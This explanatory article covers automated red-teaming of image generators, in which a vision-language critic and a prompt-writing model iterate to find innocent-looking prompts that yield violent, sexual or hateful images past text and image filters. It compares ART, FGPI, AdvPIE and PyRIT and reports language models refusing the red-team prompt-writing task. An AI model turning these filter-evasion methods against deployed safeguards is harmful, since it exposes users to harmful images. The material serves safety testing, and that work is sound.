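# Red-teaming image generators with a vision-language critic and a prompt writer

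## What are these pipelines looking for?

These pipelines look for prompts, or written descriptions, that read as harmless but lead a text-to-image model to produce violent, sexual or hateful images. Text-to-image models such as DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turn a prompt into a new picture. The people who build and study these models test them for pictures that could hurt someone, and since about 2023 researchers have handed part of that testing to other models. In one arrangement, one model examines each generated image and gives written advice on how to change the prompt, then another writes the next prompt, and they repeat this over many rounds.

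Stable Diffusion, an open model used in many of these tests, starts from random noise and gradually removes it to leave a picture that fits the prompt. Because the starting noise differs from run to run, one prompt can give very different pictures. The model learns what to associate with each word from its training data, billions of examples scraped from the web. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (Brack, Schramowski and Kersting, 2023) traces the model's unsafe output to this data.

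A language model, such as GPT-4 or Llama, is trained on a very large body of text and responds to text with text. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can answer a question about a picture in sentences. A safety detector only labels a text or an image as safe or unsafe, often with a probability, and never gives a reason.

Red-teaming means looking for a system's flaws as an attacker would, so that its owners can fix them. In these pipelines, the target model is the text-to-image model under test. The critic is the vision-language model that comments on each image, and the writer is the model that produces the next prompt. A judge, which may be a detector, a vision-language model or a person, decides whether a prompt or an image counts as safe.

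### The harmless prompt that goes wrong

An innocent description of people in an everyday scene can produce an image containing blood or nudity. OpenAI found this problem while testing DALL·E 2 and called the result "spurious content", giving the example of a request for toys that returns real guns. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) calls such prompts "implicitly adversarial", meaning that they trigger unsafe images for reasons that are not obvious from the words.

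Earlier red-teaming of image generators mostly assumed a user who wants a violent picture and either asks for it outright or words the request to slip past a filter. *ART* (2024), which introduced an early critic-and-writer pipeline, argues for studying innocent users instead, because they are the majority, any of them may receive an unsafe picture by accident, and their prompts give a filter little to catch. This argument is about how many people are exposed and doesn't settle which group causes more harm. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) adds that casual users vary in how well they understand the tools' limits, and that an unexpected image can distress them or reinforce a stereotype.

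In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart. A prompt can look harmless because the person who wrote it meant no harm or because they hid their intent well, and research on "safe prompts" collects both kinds. Quaye and colleagues ran a crowdsourcing contest that accepted both from the start. *DataPerf* (2022), the benchmark project that hosted it, distinguishes benign prompts from "subversive" ones written to get past safety filters. An automated writer doesn't fit either case well. It may imitate an ordinary user's phrasing, but it can rewrite a prompt fifty times to get a violent image, which an ordinary user would not do. A prompt found this way shows that the failure exists, but not how often real users run into it.

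Why not simply filter the prompts better? The obvious difficulty is that a text filter never sees the picture. Quaye and colleagues' data also show how little room there is for improvement. Their contest produced about 1,500 pairs of a prompt and an image that a participant considered harmful, and five professional raters then assessed each pair. The organisers ran several text detectors over the same prompts:

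- Perspective API, a toxicity detector trained on online comments, flagged 0.3% of them. The raters considered about 48% unsafe (a prompt counted as safe only if at least three of the five raters said so).
- A stricter classifier for inappropriate text flagged 54%. Nearly half of those flags fell on prompts that the raters had called safe, and the classifier still missed about two in five of the prompts that they had called unsafe.

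One filter lets nearly everything through, and the other blocks many innocent requests. Participants submitted these prompts because an image had gone wrong, so the percentages don't measure how the filters perform on everyday traffic. Even a text detector that always agreed with the human majority would pass the prompts in 789 of the pairs, and about 470 of those pairs, calculated from the published table, include an image that the raters judged unsafe. Reading the text better would not catch these cases, because the filter would have to predict what a particular target model will draw, and that changes with the model and the random noise.

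Commercial systems therefore check more than the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes classifiers that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, followed by a multimodal monitor that examines both the inputs and the generated picture. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) also check the generated images in the defence they describe in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*. They argue that methods that rewrite prompts without looking at the images let unsafe pictures through and alter prompts that needed no change.

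Image checks also miss unsafe images. The open safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion flagged only 40% of the contest images that the raters considered unsafe, partly because it focuses on sexual content.

### The success condition

Write $M$ for the target model, $p$ for a prompt and $M(p)$ for the image that the model produces from it. Let $T$ be the text judge and $I$ the image judge. An attempt succeeds when the text judge passes the prompt and the image judge flags the image:

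$$
S(p) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad T(p)=\text{safe}\ \text{ and }\ I(M(p))=\text{unsafe}; \qquad S(p)=0 \ \text{ otherwise.}
$$

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition in its pipeline, AdvPIE, which searches for as many successes as possible within a fixed number of rounds. The success rate is the share of attempts for which $S=1$. It depends on what a study counts as an attempt, since $M(p)$ is only one draw from the many pictures a prompt can produce. It also depends on the judges. In this literature, a "safe prompt" is one that the chosen text judge passes, though a person might still find it harmful.

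The two halves of the condition are hard to satisfy together because developers train image models to follow the prompt. The surest way to get a violent picture is to describe violence, but then the text judge rejects the prompt. Softer wording satisfies the text judge but usually produces a softer picture. The pipelines search for exceptions, where the target model's associations differ from what a reader would expect.

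*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this tension in an early automated system. The prompt writer was a small language model that saw a few example prompts and produced a new one. Two detectors scored the resulting image, and a prompt that did well could replace one of the examples. At first the system rewarded only harmful images. The researchers then added a second reward, at half the weight, for prompts that Perspective API rated as non-toxic. They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion and on Safe Stable Diffusion, a variant with built-in protection, which they set to four different strengths.

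| Target model | Toxic prompts: image reward only | Toxic prompts: both rewards | Unsafe images: image reward only | Unsafe images: both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 82.7% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 53.6% |
| Safe, weak | 43.6% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Safe, medium | 11.5% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| Safe, strong | 1.2% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| Safe, max | 18.8% | 1.8% | 36.2% | 21.6% |

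On plain Stable Diffusion, the share of toxic prompts fell sharply, and the share of unsafe images fell by about 40 percentage points. The unsafe-image share fell on four of the five models but rose on the weak setting. That rise is not strong evidence, because the experiment used a single set of starting examples. Mehrabi and colleagues also report that this version of their system tends to repeat a prompt once it works, so one chance success early in a run could raise the whole figure.

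Perspective API flagged almost none of the contest prompts, even though human raters thought many of them were unsafe. The drop to 6.7% therefore shows a decline in openly toxic wording, but it is much weaker evidence that a person would consider the remaining prompts innocent.

Ma and colleagues build the trade-off into a single number. Their system rates the harmfulness of the image and of the prompt separately, each from −1 to 1, and combines the two:

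$$
s = 0.8\, s^{\text{img}} - 0.2\, s^{\text{txt}}
$$

A very harmful image, rated 0.9, gets a combined score of 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54 if the prompt is just as openly harmful, and 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90 if the prompt looks entirely innocent, at −0.9. But an equally innocent prompt with a mildly harmful image, rated 0.3, scores only 0.42. That is less than the 0.54 for the openly harmful prompt, which the success condition would reject. A system can therefore do well on the combined score that guides its search and still fail the success condition. Ma and colleagues chose the unequal weights to keep the search from becoming too conservative.

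### From volunteers to models

Before researchers automated the search at scale, they asked people to do it in the Adversarial Nibbler contest, which opened to the public in July 2023. A participant typed a prompt and saw up to twelve images from five models, in random order and without the models' names. Anyone who found a harmful image could select it, answer four questions about the prompt and the harm, and submit the pair. Each of five professional raters then added 0.2 points to the participant's total if they considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe, so the score is a graded version of the success condition.

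In the first round, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. They tried some 12,000 different prompts and submitted about 1,240. One participant submitted more than a third of the pairs. For half of the submissions, participants reported using no particular attack, which fits the idea that many of these failures don't require malice. People also found it hard to meet both halves of the condition. Only about 31% of the submitted pairs combined a prompt the raters considered safe with an image they considered unsafe (calculated from the same table).

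Quaye and colleagues give no budget for the contest. Fourteen professionals produced five assessments for each of 1,518 pairs, and each assessment took just over five minutes, so checking one round took roughly 630 hours of paid work, excluding the volunteers' time. Later rounds brought the collection to 6,105 prompts, of which 3,748 were unique.

The work is also unpleasant. The organisers blurred each image until a rater chose to reveal it, and they gave participants guidance on handling traumatic imagery, including advice to take breaks. They hired professional raters, who had access to tailored support, because they thought it unethical to make volunteers check other people's submissions as a condition of taking part. They still describe "significant human effort and mental pressure", and consider it infeasible to gather a hundred times as much data by hand.

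Mehrabi and colleagues automate red-teaming because human red-teaming is expensive and hard to scale, and they prefer detectors to human feedback partly to spare people exposure to harmful images. *ART* likewise cites the expense of crowdsourcing and the difficulty of protecting crowdworkers. The amount of testing needed seems to be a strong reason to automate, particularly since each new target model has to be tested again.

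Quaye and colleagues (2025), who include several of the contest's organisers, warn that purely automatic methods tend to settle on a few monotonous prompts that do not resemble what people type. They instead gave four language models 1,000 of the contest's prompts as starting points, along with strategies drawn from the participants' notes, and obtained 27,650 new prompts. They report that the new prompts had success rates comparable to those of the human prompts, as measured by image detectors, and covered a much wider range of places and cultures. The volunteers' coverage had gaps, since nobody in Africa took part in the contest's first round.

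A volunteer who saw a failed attempt could tell what went wrong and adjust. The automated prompt writer in FLIRT learned only from which prompts scored well. It had no description of what each picture contained or which words had produced it. A critic can supply that description, but this requires running another large model in every round. The first question is what the critic's description adds to a score.

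The second is how to judge the results. If a text detector decides which of the contest's prompts were safe, while the human raters still judge the images, the share of pairs that meet the condition rises from 31% to about 56% for the same prompts and images.

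## How does a round between critic and writer work?

The pipeline in *ART*, which goes by the same name, starts each run with a neutral request for a picture of a cat. The tester chooses one of seven harmful categories, such as hate or violence, and supplies the researchers' list of keywords for it. Both stay the same throughout the run. Before the target model has drawn anything, the writer rewrites the cat prompt to suit the category, relying on its training alone. Each round then has four steps:

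1. The target model generates an image from the current prompt.
2. The critic receives the image, the prompt, the category and the keywords, and writes instructions for changing the prompt so that the next image fits the category better.
3. The writer receives the same prompt, category and keywords along with the critic's instructions, but not the image. It produces a new prompt.
4. The new prompt replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

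The critic is a version of LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model, and the writer is a version of Llama 2. Each has about seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so both are small compared with commercial systems. The researchers fine-tuned both models, which means they trained them further on examples of this task.

The critic must write at least 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) about each picture, which comes to several hundred words of advice. Both models run at a very high temperature, a setting that raises the chance of unlikely words. The researchers chose it to get prompts that differ from those in the training data.

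Much of this advice is generic. In one of the three sample exchanges in *ART*, the critic lists ten suggestions about things like the subject, setting and lighting without mentioning anything specific to the picture. In the other two, it mentions details that could have come from the prompt as easily as from the image. This may be because the language model that wrote the critic's training examples worked from text alone. The researchers expect the instructions to show developers how the writer arrives at its prompts, but advice this general would not explain much.

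Neither model keeps a record of earlier rounds. To save memory, the researchers pass along only the latest prompt, so if round 12 weakens a promising prompt, round 13 starts from the weaker version. FLIRT, the earlier score-based system, did keep its most successful prompts as examples.

*ART* runs its judges only after the last round. Four text detectors check every prompt. For each prompt that passes, the target model generates five new images from different random noise, and six image detectors check them. The critic never receives the verdicts, and the image it commented on is not included in the final count. The researchers attribute the writer's mild wording to its training data, from which they had removed unsafe prompts using text detectors.

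A run lasts 50 rounds even if an early prompt works. Each round takes about 20 seconds, including image generation, so a run takes about 17 minutes. The researchers ran each of the seven categories five times, which comes to nearly ten hours per target model, not counting the final judging (calculated from their figures). They used four graphics cards: one each for the critic, the writer and the target model, and a fourth for all the detectors.

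### Two rounds in search of rain

As a harmless example, suppose the tester wants pictures of rain from prompts that never mention rain. The text judge rejects any prompt that mentions it, and the image judge flags any picture that shows rain falling.

The writer first turns the cat prompt into "a cat on a city street in autumn". In the first round, the target model draws a cat on a dry pavement under a grey sky. The critic notes that the sky fits but the pavement doesn't, and suggests adding something people carry in bad weather. The writer changes the prompt to "a cat under an umbrella on a city street".

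In the second round, the target model draws the umbrella in bright sunshine, so it looks like a parasol. The critic points this out and suggests a darker scene with reflections on the ground. The writer produces "a cat under an umbrella at dusk, street lamps reflected in the pavement". The target model adds a downpour when it draws an image from this prompt.

The tester now has a success, but nothing in ART registers it. The critic's instructions always aim to bring the picture closer to the target, so the next one is to add still more rain. The writer may then put the word "rain" into the prompt, which the text judge would reject, and the search would continue from there. The successful prompt stays in the record, where the judges can identify it later, but neither the critic nor the writer can return to it.

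The critic in this example also gives more detailed feedback than the one in ART's sample exchanges. Its first comment separates what already fits from what is missing.

### Running the detectors in every round

*Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FGPI, a system that receives the detectors' verdicts as it searches and uses a single vision-language model as both critic and writer.

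A run can start from an existing prompt, and the researchers collected 560 of these from Lexica, a public gallery of prompts and images. The model can also write its own first prompt from a category and a keyword. Once the target model has drawn an image, three text detectors check the prompt and five image detectors check the picture. A single alarm is enough to label either one unsafe. The model receives both labels along with the prompt, the image, the category and the keywords, and then works through three stages:

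- **Feedback:** it describes the image, compares it with the target and assesses the prompt in light of the labels.
- **Guidance:** it writes instructions for changing the prompt and gives reasons for them.
- **Rewrite:** it produces a new prompt of at most about 50 tokens.

The target model generates an image from the new prompt, and the detectors check the result. The run stops if the prompt passes but the image fails. Otherwise, another round begins.

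The two labels matter because different failures need opposite corrections. In the search for rain, a dry street gets "safe" for both the prompt and the picture, so the next prompt must bring the scene closer to rain. If the writer had mentioned drizzle and the target model had drawn it, both labels would be "unsafe". The picture would already show rain, and the next prompt would need milder wording. ART's critic doesn't receive these labels and recommends a closer match in both cases.

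ART's critic responds to a new picture in every round, so Xu and colleagues' claim that ART "lacks a feedback mechanism" seems too strong. ART does lack a verdict on whether an attempt has worked.

The detectors can also end a search too early because they check only whether an image is harmful, not whether it belongs to the category under test. A search for one kind of harm can therefore stop at an image of another. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the vision-language model could eventually judge the images itself.

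FGPI has no more memory than ART. Each round starts from the latest prompt, its image and the two labels, so the model has no record of which ideas it has already tried or whether the previous attempt came closer.

### Keeping a memory of earlier attempts

AdvPIE, a system by Ma and colleagues, goes back to two models and adds a memory. Its policy agent is the writer. Its judge agent acts as the critic, although it only explains its ratings and leaves the writer to work out what to change.

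For both the prompt and the image, the critic returns four things:

- a label, safe or unsafe
- a score from −1 to 1
- the category of harm, if there is one
- a rationale, or written reason for the rating

The critic also describes the image. In the main experiments, the target model draws three images per round, and the one the critic scores as most harmful goes forward. The writer also receives that image, whereas ART's writer works from text alone.

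Ma and colleagues use Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, as the critic and LLaVA-1.6 as the writer, without further training either model. They could not test stronger commercial models as the writer because those models refuse the task.

The memory has three parts. The first is a list of the earlier prompts that led to the most harmful images, and the writer receives these prompts as examples. The second is a comparison of the last two image scores, which shows whether the latest change helped. The third is a running average for every token that has appeared in a prompt, which AdvPIE uses to adjust the writer's word choice.

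These averages use the combined score introduced earlier (0.8 times image harm minus 0.2 times prompt harm). For the search for rain, read "harm" as "rain". Suppose the critic rates the first picture, with its dry street, at −0.6 and the prompt, which does not suggest rain at all, at −0.9. The combined score is

$$
0.8 \times (-0.6) - 0.2 \times (-0.9) = -0.30
$$

Suppose the later prompt, with the umbrella at dusk, leads to a picture rated 0.7, and the prompt itself gets −0.8:

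$$
0.8 \times 0.7 - 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0.72
$$

AdvPIE gives each prompt's score to every token in it, then averages each token's scores across prompts. If we leave out the sunny umbrella for simplicity and treat each word as one token, "umbrella" averages 0.72, "autumn" averages −0.30, and "street", which appears in both prompts, averages 0.21.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. AdvPIE adjusts these probabilities before each choice. In the next prompt, "umbrella" becomes noticeably more likely, "street" slightly more likely and "autumn" less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on how widely the writer's ratings of the candidate tokens vary at that point, which keeps it from overriding the sentence's grammar. The more often a token with a positive average recurs, the smaller its boost, so that the writer doesn't keep repeating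 the same few words.

This is a crude way to assign credit. "Cat" also appears in both prompts, so it gets the same boost as "street", although cats have nothing to do with rain. Over many prompts, the scores of irrelevant words should drift towards the average, but a word that has appeared only once or twice just has the score its prompts happened to get.

The direction of the text score is also unclear. The formula only makes sense if a higher text score means a more harmful prompt, but Ma and colleagues' published instructions for rating prompts use the opposite scale, on which 1 means completely safe. Their software may reverse the sign before combining the scores. If it doesn't, the umbrella prompt would get 0.40 instead of 0.72, and the formula would penalise prompts for looking harmless.

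It is also hard to tell how much of the critic's verdict on the prompt reaches the writer. The published template for the writer's input has fields for the image's description, label, score, category and rationale, but no separate field for the verdict on the prompt. That verdict may therefore influence the writer mainly through the token averages.

Many prompts in the sample runs break off mid-sentence, probably because the settings limit the writer to 77 tokens for open target models. In one run, the nineteenth prompt begins with praise for the previous picture and advice for improving it, as if the writer were acting as the critic.

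In principle, AdvPIE separates the critic that guides the search from the judges that count the successes. When the target is an open model, a text filter removes openly harmful prompts in every round, but the final image judges have no influence on the search. However, one of those image judges is Gemma 3, the same model that guides the search as the critic.

The table compares the three designs.

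| | ART | FGPI | AdvPIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Critic and writer, both fine-tuned | One fine-tuned model in both roles | Critic and writer, neither fine-tuned |
| What the critic receives | Image, prompt, category, keywords | The same, plus the detectors' verdicts on prompt and image | Image, prompt, category |
| What the critic produces | Instructions for changing the prompt | Description of the image, then instructions with reasons | Label, score, category and rationale for both prompt and image |
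| What the writer receives | Prompt, instructions, category, keywords | Everything above, since it is the same model | Previous prompt, one image, the critic's assessment of it, successful earlier prompts |
| What the writer produces | Next prompt | Next prompt | Next prompt, with adjusted token probabilities |
| Memory between rounds | Latest prompt only | Latest prompt, image and verdicts only | Best earlier prompts, last two image scores, token averages |
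| When the judges act | After all rounds | In every round, and a success ends the run | Text filter in every round, image judges only for the final count |

### One model or two?

*ART* argues that splitting the work between two models gives each an easier task to learn. The critic learns to turn a picture into advice, and the writer learns to turn advice into a prompt. A single model would have to understand the picture, connect it with a category of harm and write a prompt that reads as harmless. The researchers expect this to require better training data and a larger model, which would slow training and testing. They say that a vision-language model performs worse when it rewrites prompts directly, but they report no test of a single-model version.

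Xu and colleagues think that running several models together makes testing less efficient. They use a single model, which can also refer to the picture while it writes the next prompt. ART's writer has only the critic's description of the picture, so it misses anything the critic leaves out. If the description omits the sunshine around the umbrella, the writer has no reason to change the weather.

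FGPI gives some reason to doubt that a single model would have to be larger. Xu and colleagues built it from the same seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA that ART uses for its critic alone. Training it took about three hours on two graphics cards, while training ART's two models took about 22 hours on four. The times are not directly comparable, because the cards were of different types and ART used far more training examples, but they give no reason to think a single model is especially slow to train.

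FGPI also had more successes than ART when Xu and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the systems differ in too many ways to credit the result to using a single model. FGPI learned from different examples, including failed prompts and ways to repair them. It also received the detectors' verdicts and could stop as soon as they indicated success. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The verdicts seem a particularly likely cause because they show the model what kind of correction it needs.

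AdvPIE doesn't settle the question either. It uses two models, but it also has a memory and no fine-tuning, and Ma and colleagues compare it with ART rather than FGPI.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Xu and colleagues that used a single model and varied how its work was divided. In one version, FGPI produced its feedback, guidance and rewrite in a single answer. In the other, it produced them in three consecutive exchanges. Both versions had up to three rounds.

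| Starting prompts | Number of runs | Successes, single answer | Successes, three exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Lexica gallery | 560 | 429 (77%) | 424 (76%) |
| From a set of sexual and other unsafe prompts | 231 | 164 (71%) | 181 (78%) |

These figures count only successes with safe prompts. They also correct an apparent error in the published tables, which list more successes with safe prompts than total successes for the three-exchange version. That is impossible, and the category totals suggest that the two columns were swapped.

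Dividing the work made almost no difference on the gallery prompts but improved results on the other set by about seven percentage points. Xu and colleagues suspect that the single-answer version did worse there because their training data contained few prompts of that kind. If so, smaller steps may help most on unfamiliar cases, which would fit ART's idea that simpler tasks are easier to learn. But the same model had the picture available at every stage, so the experiment doesn't show how a separate writer would do without it.

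A proper test would start with one base model and keep the training examples, verdicts and number of rounds the same. In one condition, a single copy would do both jobs. In another, one copy would be the critic and a second would be the writer. A third condition could also give the writer the image, to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of hiding the image. None of the three papers reports such a comparison. Until someone runs one, the choice between one model and two looks like a matter of engineering convenience, and access to verdicts and earlier attempts seems more likely to affect the results.

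### Microsoft's PyRIT

Researchers have applied the same division of labour to commercial services that have their own filters. PyRIT, one of the best-known general tools for this kind of testing, is an open toolkit used by Microsoft's red team. Microsoft (2024) describes a loop in which an agent sends a prompt to the system under test, a scoring engine rates the response, and the agent sends a new prompt "based on scoring feedback". The agent corresponds roughly to the writer and the scoring engine to the critic.

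Microsoft's *Red Teaming Attack (Multi-Turn)* explains that the tester chooses a language model to write the prompts for attacks that run over several turns. In an example for image generators, Microsoft's *OpenAI Image Target* pairs an image model with a scorer that answers a true-or-false question.

PyRIT passes "scoring feedback" back to the prompt-writing model, but when the system under test produces images, it is unconfirmed whether that feedback is only a verdict or also includes a written reason. This matters because the prompt-writing model may have no other information about the image. A true-or-false answer alone would leave it in much the same position as FLIRT's prompt writer, while a written reason would bring the loop closer to AdvPIE, whose critic explains its rating but leaves the writer to decide what to change.

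## What do the models learn from red-team data?

A tester who uses PyRIT has to choose a language model to write the prompts, and many of the obvious candidates refuse. *ART* reports that GPT-4 and most other language models would not even explain how to turn one prompt into another, because the harmful categories broke their usage rules. *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the models that don't refuse haven't been trained for the task, which is a second reason to train one specially.

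The refusals are inconsistent, though. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, wrote the advice that GPT-4 refused to write. Wang and colleagues got 6,000 adversarial prompts from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial Google model, and Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o to write AdvPIE's 330 harmless starting prompts. Whether a model refuses seems to depend a lot on the exact request. But a pipeline that runs for thousands of rounds needs a prompt writer that never refuses, and a small open model with special training is one option.

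### From a prompt gallery to training pairs

ART's training data began with the Lexica gallery. The researchers had ChatGPT suggest topics for each of seven categories of harmful content, then chose 81 keywords by hand. They searched the gallery for each keyword and collected 1,000 prompts and their images each time.

The researchers then dropped any prompt that at least one of three text detectors flagged, along with its pictures. From what was left, they kept a prompt and picture pair if any of three image detectors flagged the picture. Each remaining prompt had therefore already met the success condition for someone on Lexica, as measured by the detectors.

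There are 8,183 different prompts, and each belongs to 1.9 categories on average, so the category totals add up to 15,607 pairs. A typical prompt has about 25 words, and lengths range from 1 to 171 words.

Each entry's category label comes from the Lexica search that returned it. The one full entry that *ART* prints was found using two sexual phrases, neither of which appears in its prompt. The researchers describe no step that checks whether a picture fits its category, so a "hate" entry is roughly one that Lexica returned for the hate keywords and whose picture a detector flagged.

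This is also an odd source of innocent prompts. ART is meant to protect ordinary users who get a harmful picture by accident, but some of the people whose prompts turn up in a search for gore presumably intended to make violent pictures. The text detectors can't tell the two groups apart.

### Advice from a model that saw no picture

The gallery has prompts and pictures but no advice, so the researchers had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 write examples for the critic. For each example, they drew two prompt-picture pairs at random from different categories. The reference pair supplied a prompt to change and its picture, and the target pair supplied a prompt that already worked for the target category. Llama 3 received both prompts and the target category, but neither picture, and wrote general instructions for turning the reference prompt into the target prompt.

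As a harmless example, suppose the categories are kinds of weather. The reference, from the snow category, pairs a snowy picture with a prompt about children in mittens outside a cabin. The target, from the rain category, uses the earlier prompt about a cat under an umbrella at dusk. Llama 3 compares the two prompts and suggests moving the scene to a city street, replacing the mittens with an umbrella and adding reflections on the pavement. The critic then trains on the snowy picture, the mittens prompt and the word "rain", with these suggestions as the correct answer.

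Write $p$ for a prompt, $i$ for an image and $c$ for a category, with $r$ for the reference and $t$ for the target. If $L$ is Llama 3 and $s$ is its advice, each training item looks like this:

$$
s = L(p_r,\, p_t,\, c_t), \qquad \text{critic learns: } (i_r,\, p_r,\, c_t) \rightarrow s
$$

The picture $i_r$ played no part in producing $s$. The advice would have been the same whether the picture showed a blizzard or a light dusting of snow. So once the critic has the prompt, the picture doesn't further help it match the answer.

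The advice contains details from the target prompt $p_t$, which the critic never receives and can only guess at. In one published item, the original prompt describes a masked robber in a bank, but the advice recommends adding flowers and butterflies, which appear in the target prompt, a still life.

The researchers made 29,745 items like this, which should teach the critic what wording goes with each category but do little to make it use the picture. That weakens the claim that the critic bases its advice on an understanding of the image. LLaVA could describe pictures before this training and probably still can, but the training doesn't reward it for using that ability. Every training picture had also set off an image detector, so the training included none of the harmless pictures that the critic receives whenever an attempt fails.

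*ART* reports no test of how much the picture affects the critic's advice. An easy test would be to give the critic the wrong picture for a prompt and compare its advice with what it gives for the right one.

### What the writer learns from the critic

The trained critic, $C$, then wrote the advice for the writer's training data. It received a reference picture, the prompt that went with it and a target category, and produced its own advice, $s'$. The writer had to turn the reference prompt into the target prompt with the help of that advice:

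$$
s' = C(i_r,\, p_r,\, c_t), \qquad \text{writer learns: } (p_r,\, s',\, c_t) \rightarrow p_t
$$

This produced 31,086 items for training and 1,646 for testing.

Here the critic receives only the target prompt's category and keywords. Given the children in mittens and the word "rain", it might suggest raincoats and puddles, but the correct answer is still the cat under the umbrella, which the advice does not point to. In the example for the writer that *ART* prints, the original prompt describes a soldier in a polluted landscape, the advice keeps the soldier, and the answer is a comic-book drawing of a different person.

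A writer that fitted these examples perfectly would ignore both the old prompt and the advice, and produce a typical gallery prompt for the category. The real writer may not go that far, since language models tend to pick up words and ideas from the text they receive. But ART's writer appears to use the base version of Llama 2, which has no extra training in following instructions. These examples may therefore have been its main training in following advice, and they trained it to give advice little weight.

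If that is right, ART's loop works largely by drawing a new gallery-style prompt in each round. This could still find plenty of failures, because the gallery prompts came from past failures, but the critic would contribute less to finding them.

The prompt writer may also have memorised one of its published successes. The prompt uses a harmless substance that looks like blood, and Xu and colleagues print an almost identical one as an example from Lexica. Alternatively, they may have taken it from *ART* and given the wrong source, since two researchers worked on both projects. *ART* mentions five training prompts with the same disguise and presents the result as a relationship that the models learned.

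The writer doesn't only copy, however. Another of its successes shows two celebrities fighting, and their names never appear together in a training prompt.

### FGPI's dialogues

Xu and colleagues also had a large language model write their training data, but they told it what was in the images. They started with prompts and images from the Adversarial Nibbler contest, ART's gallery pairs and an earlier dataset called Unsafe Diffusion. A vision-language model described each image. Llama 3.3, again with 70 billion parameters, then received the description, the prompt, the target category and the detectors' results.

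From these it wrote a dialogue in three turns, one each for FGPI's feedback, guidance and rewrite stages. It could also draw on a short list of strategies, taken partly from the contest, so FGPI learned some of its approach from the volunteers.

Llama 3.3 never saw the pictures either, but it had a description. If the description mentions sunshine, Llama 3.3 can write feedback that the weather is wrong. FGPI receives the picture during training, so it can learn to detect sunshine and give the same feedback. The description is the weak point, because FGPI will learn any mistake in it.

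Some of the starting examples had failed, either because the picture was harmless or because the prompt triggered a text detector, and Llama 3.3 tried to improve them. The others had already succeeded, so the researchers ran the process in reverse.

In the search for rain, a reversed example might start from the umbrella prompt that produced a downpour. Llama 3.3 identifies why the prompt succeeded and rewrites it to remove the cause, so the new prompt might describe a cat on a sunny street. An image model generates a picture from the new prompt, and the detectors check both. The dialogue then starts with the sunny-street prompt and gives the umbrella prompt as the answer.

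These reversed examples seem more reliable than the rest of the data, because the answer is a prompt that has already worked. When Llama 3.3 tries to improve a failed prompt, its attempt becomes the answer, and Xu and colleagues don't describe any check that it works. They also don't say how many examples of each kind there are.

Of the 6,398 dialogues in the finished dataset, 5,671 start from a failure in which both the prompt and the picture are safe, and 727 start from one in which both are unsafe. So about 89% of FGPI's training dialogues teach it to make a picture more harmful, and 11% teach it to soften a prompt. The researchers wrote ten versions of the question for each turn and mixed them at random, so that the model would learn the task rather than one phrasing.

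### Low-rank adaptation

Both teams trained their models with low-rank adaptation, a cheaper alternative to changing every parameter. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large matrices, or grids of numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves each chosen matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction, which it builds by multiplying two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$
W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A
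$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. It limits how complicated the correction can be, and the fixed setting $\alpha$ controls the correction's strength.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with seven billion parameters, holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. At rank 128, they hold about a million, or 6%.

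| | ART's critic | ART's writer | FGPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (7 billion) | LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion) |
| Training items | 29,745 | 31,086 | 6,398 |
| Source of the correct answers | Llama 3, working from two prompts and a category | Gallery prompts | Llama 3.3, working from an image description and verdicts, plus known successes |
| Rank $r$ | 128 | 8 | 128 |
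| Setting $\alpha$ | 256 | 32 | 256 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Training time | 14.6 hours on four cards | 7.4 hours on four cards | About 3 hours on two cards |

Training took 88 GPU-hours for ART's two models and about six for FGPI, which used faster GPUs. Neither figure includes the compute used to make the data, which required a model ten times the size of the ones being trained.

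A tester needs to train the critic and writer only once. *ART* ran the same pair against three versions of Stable Diffusion and against FLUX, a newer image model, without retraining either. Ma and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe ART as requiring "model-specific finetuning".

### Is the training necessary?

AdvPIE adapts only through its memory of earlier attempts, without training on red-team data. Its prompt writer is the same version of LLaVA-1.6 that ART's researchers used as the base for their critic, so it didn't have the advantage of a better model. AdvPIE still had higher success rates than ART in Ma and colleagues' own tests.

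This suggests that a writer can do the job without red-team training. It doesn't show whether training helps, because AdvPIE also has a memory and lets its writer see the picture. Running ART or FGPI with untrained versions of their own models, and changing nothing else, would test that. *ART* doesn't report such a test, and the main experiments by Xu and colleagues compare FGPI only with other systems.

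Wang and colleagues instead use more training and no critic. They fine-tune a small language model on example rewrites, including some that had already worked against Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write the kinds of prompts whose results score well. The scores reward harmful images, variety, and prompts and images that pass the filters.

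The prompt writer learns from thousands of attempts without any description of the pictures. But Wang and colleagues train a separate writer for each image model and type of harm. The training also needs a harm score for every picture, even those a filter would block, so it only works for open models or for companies testing their own.

### Data that nobody checked

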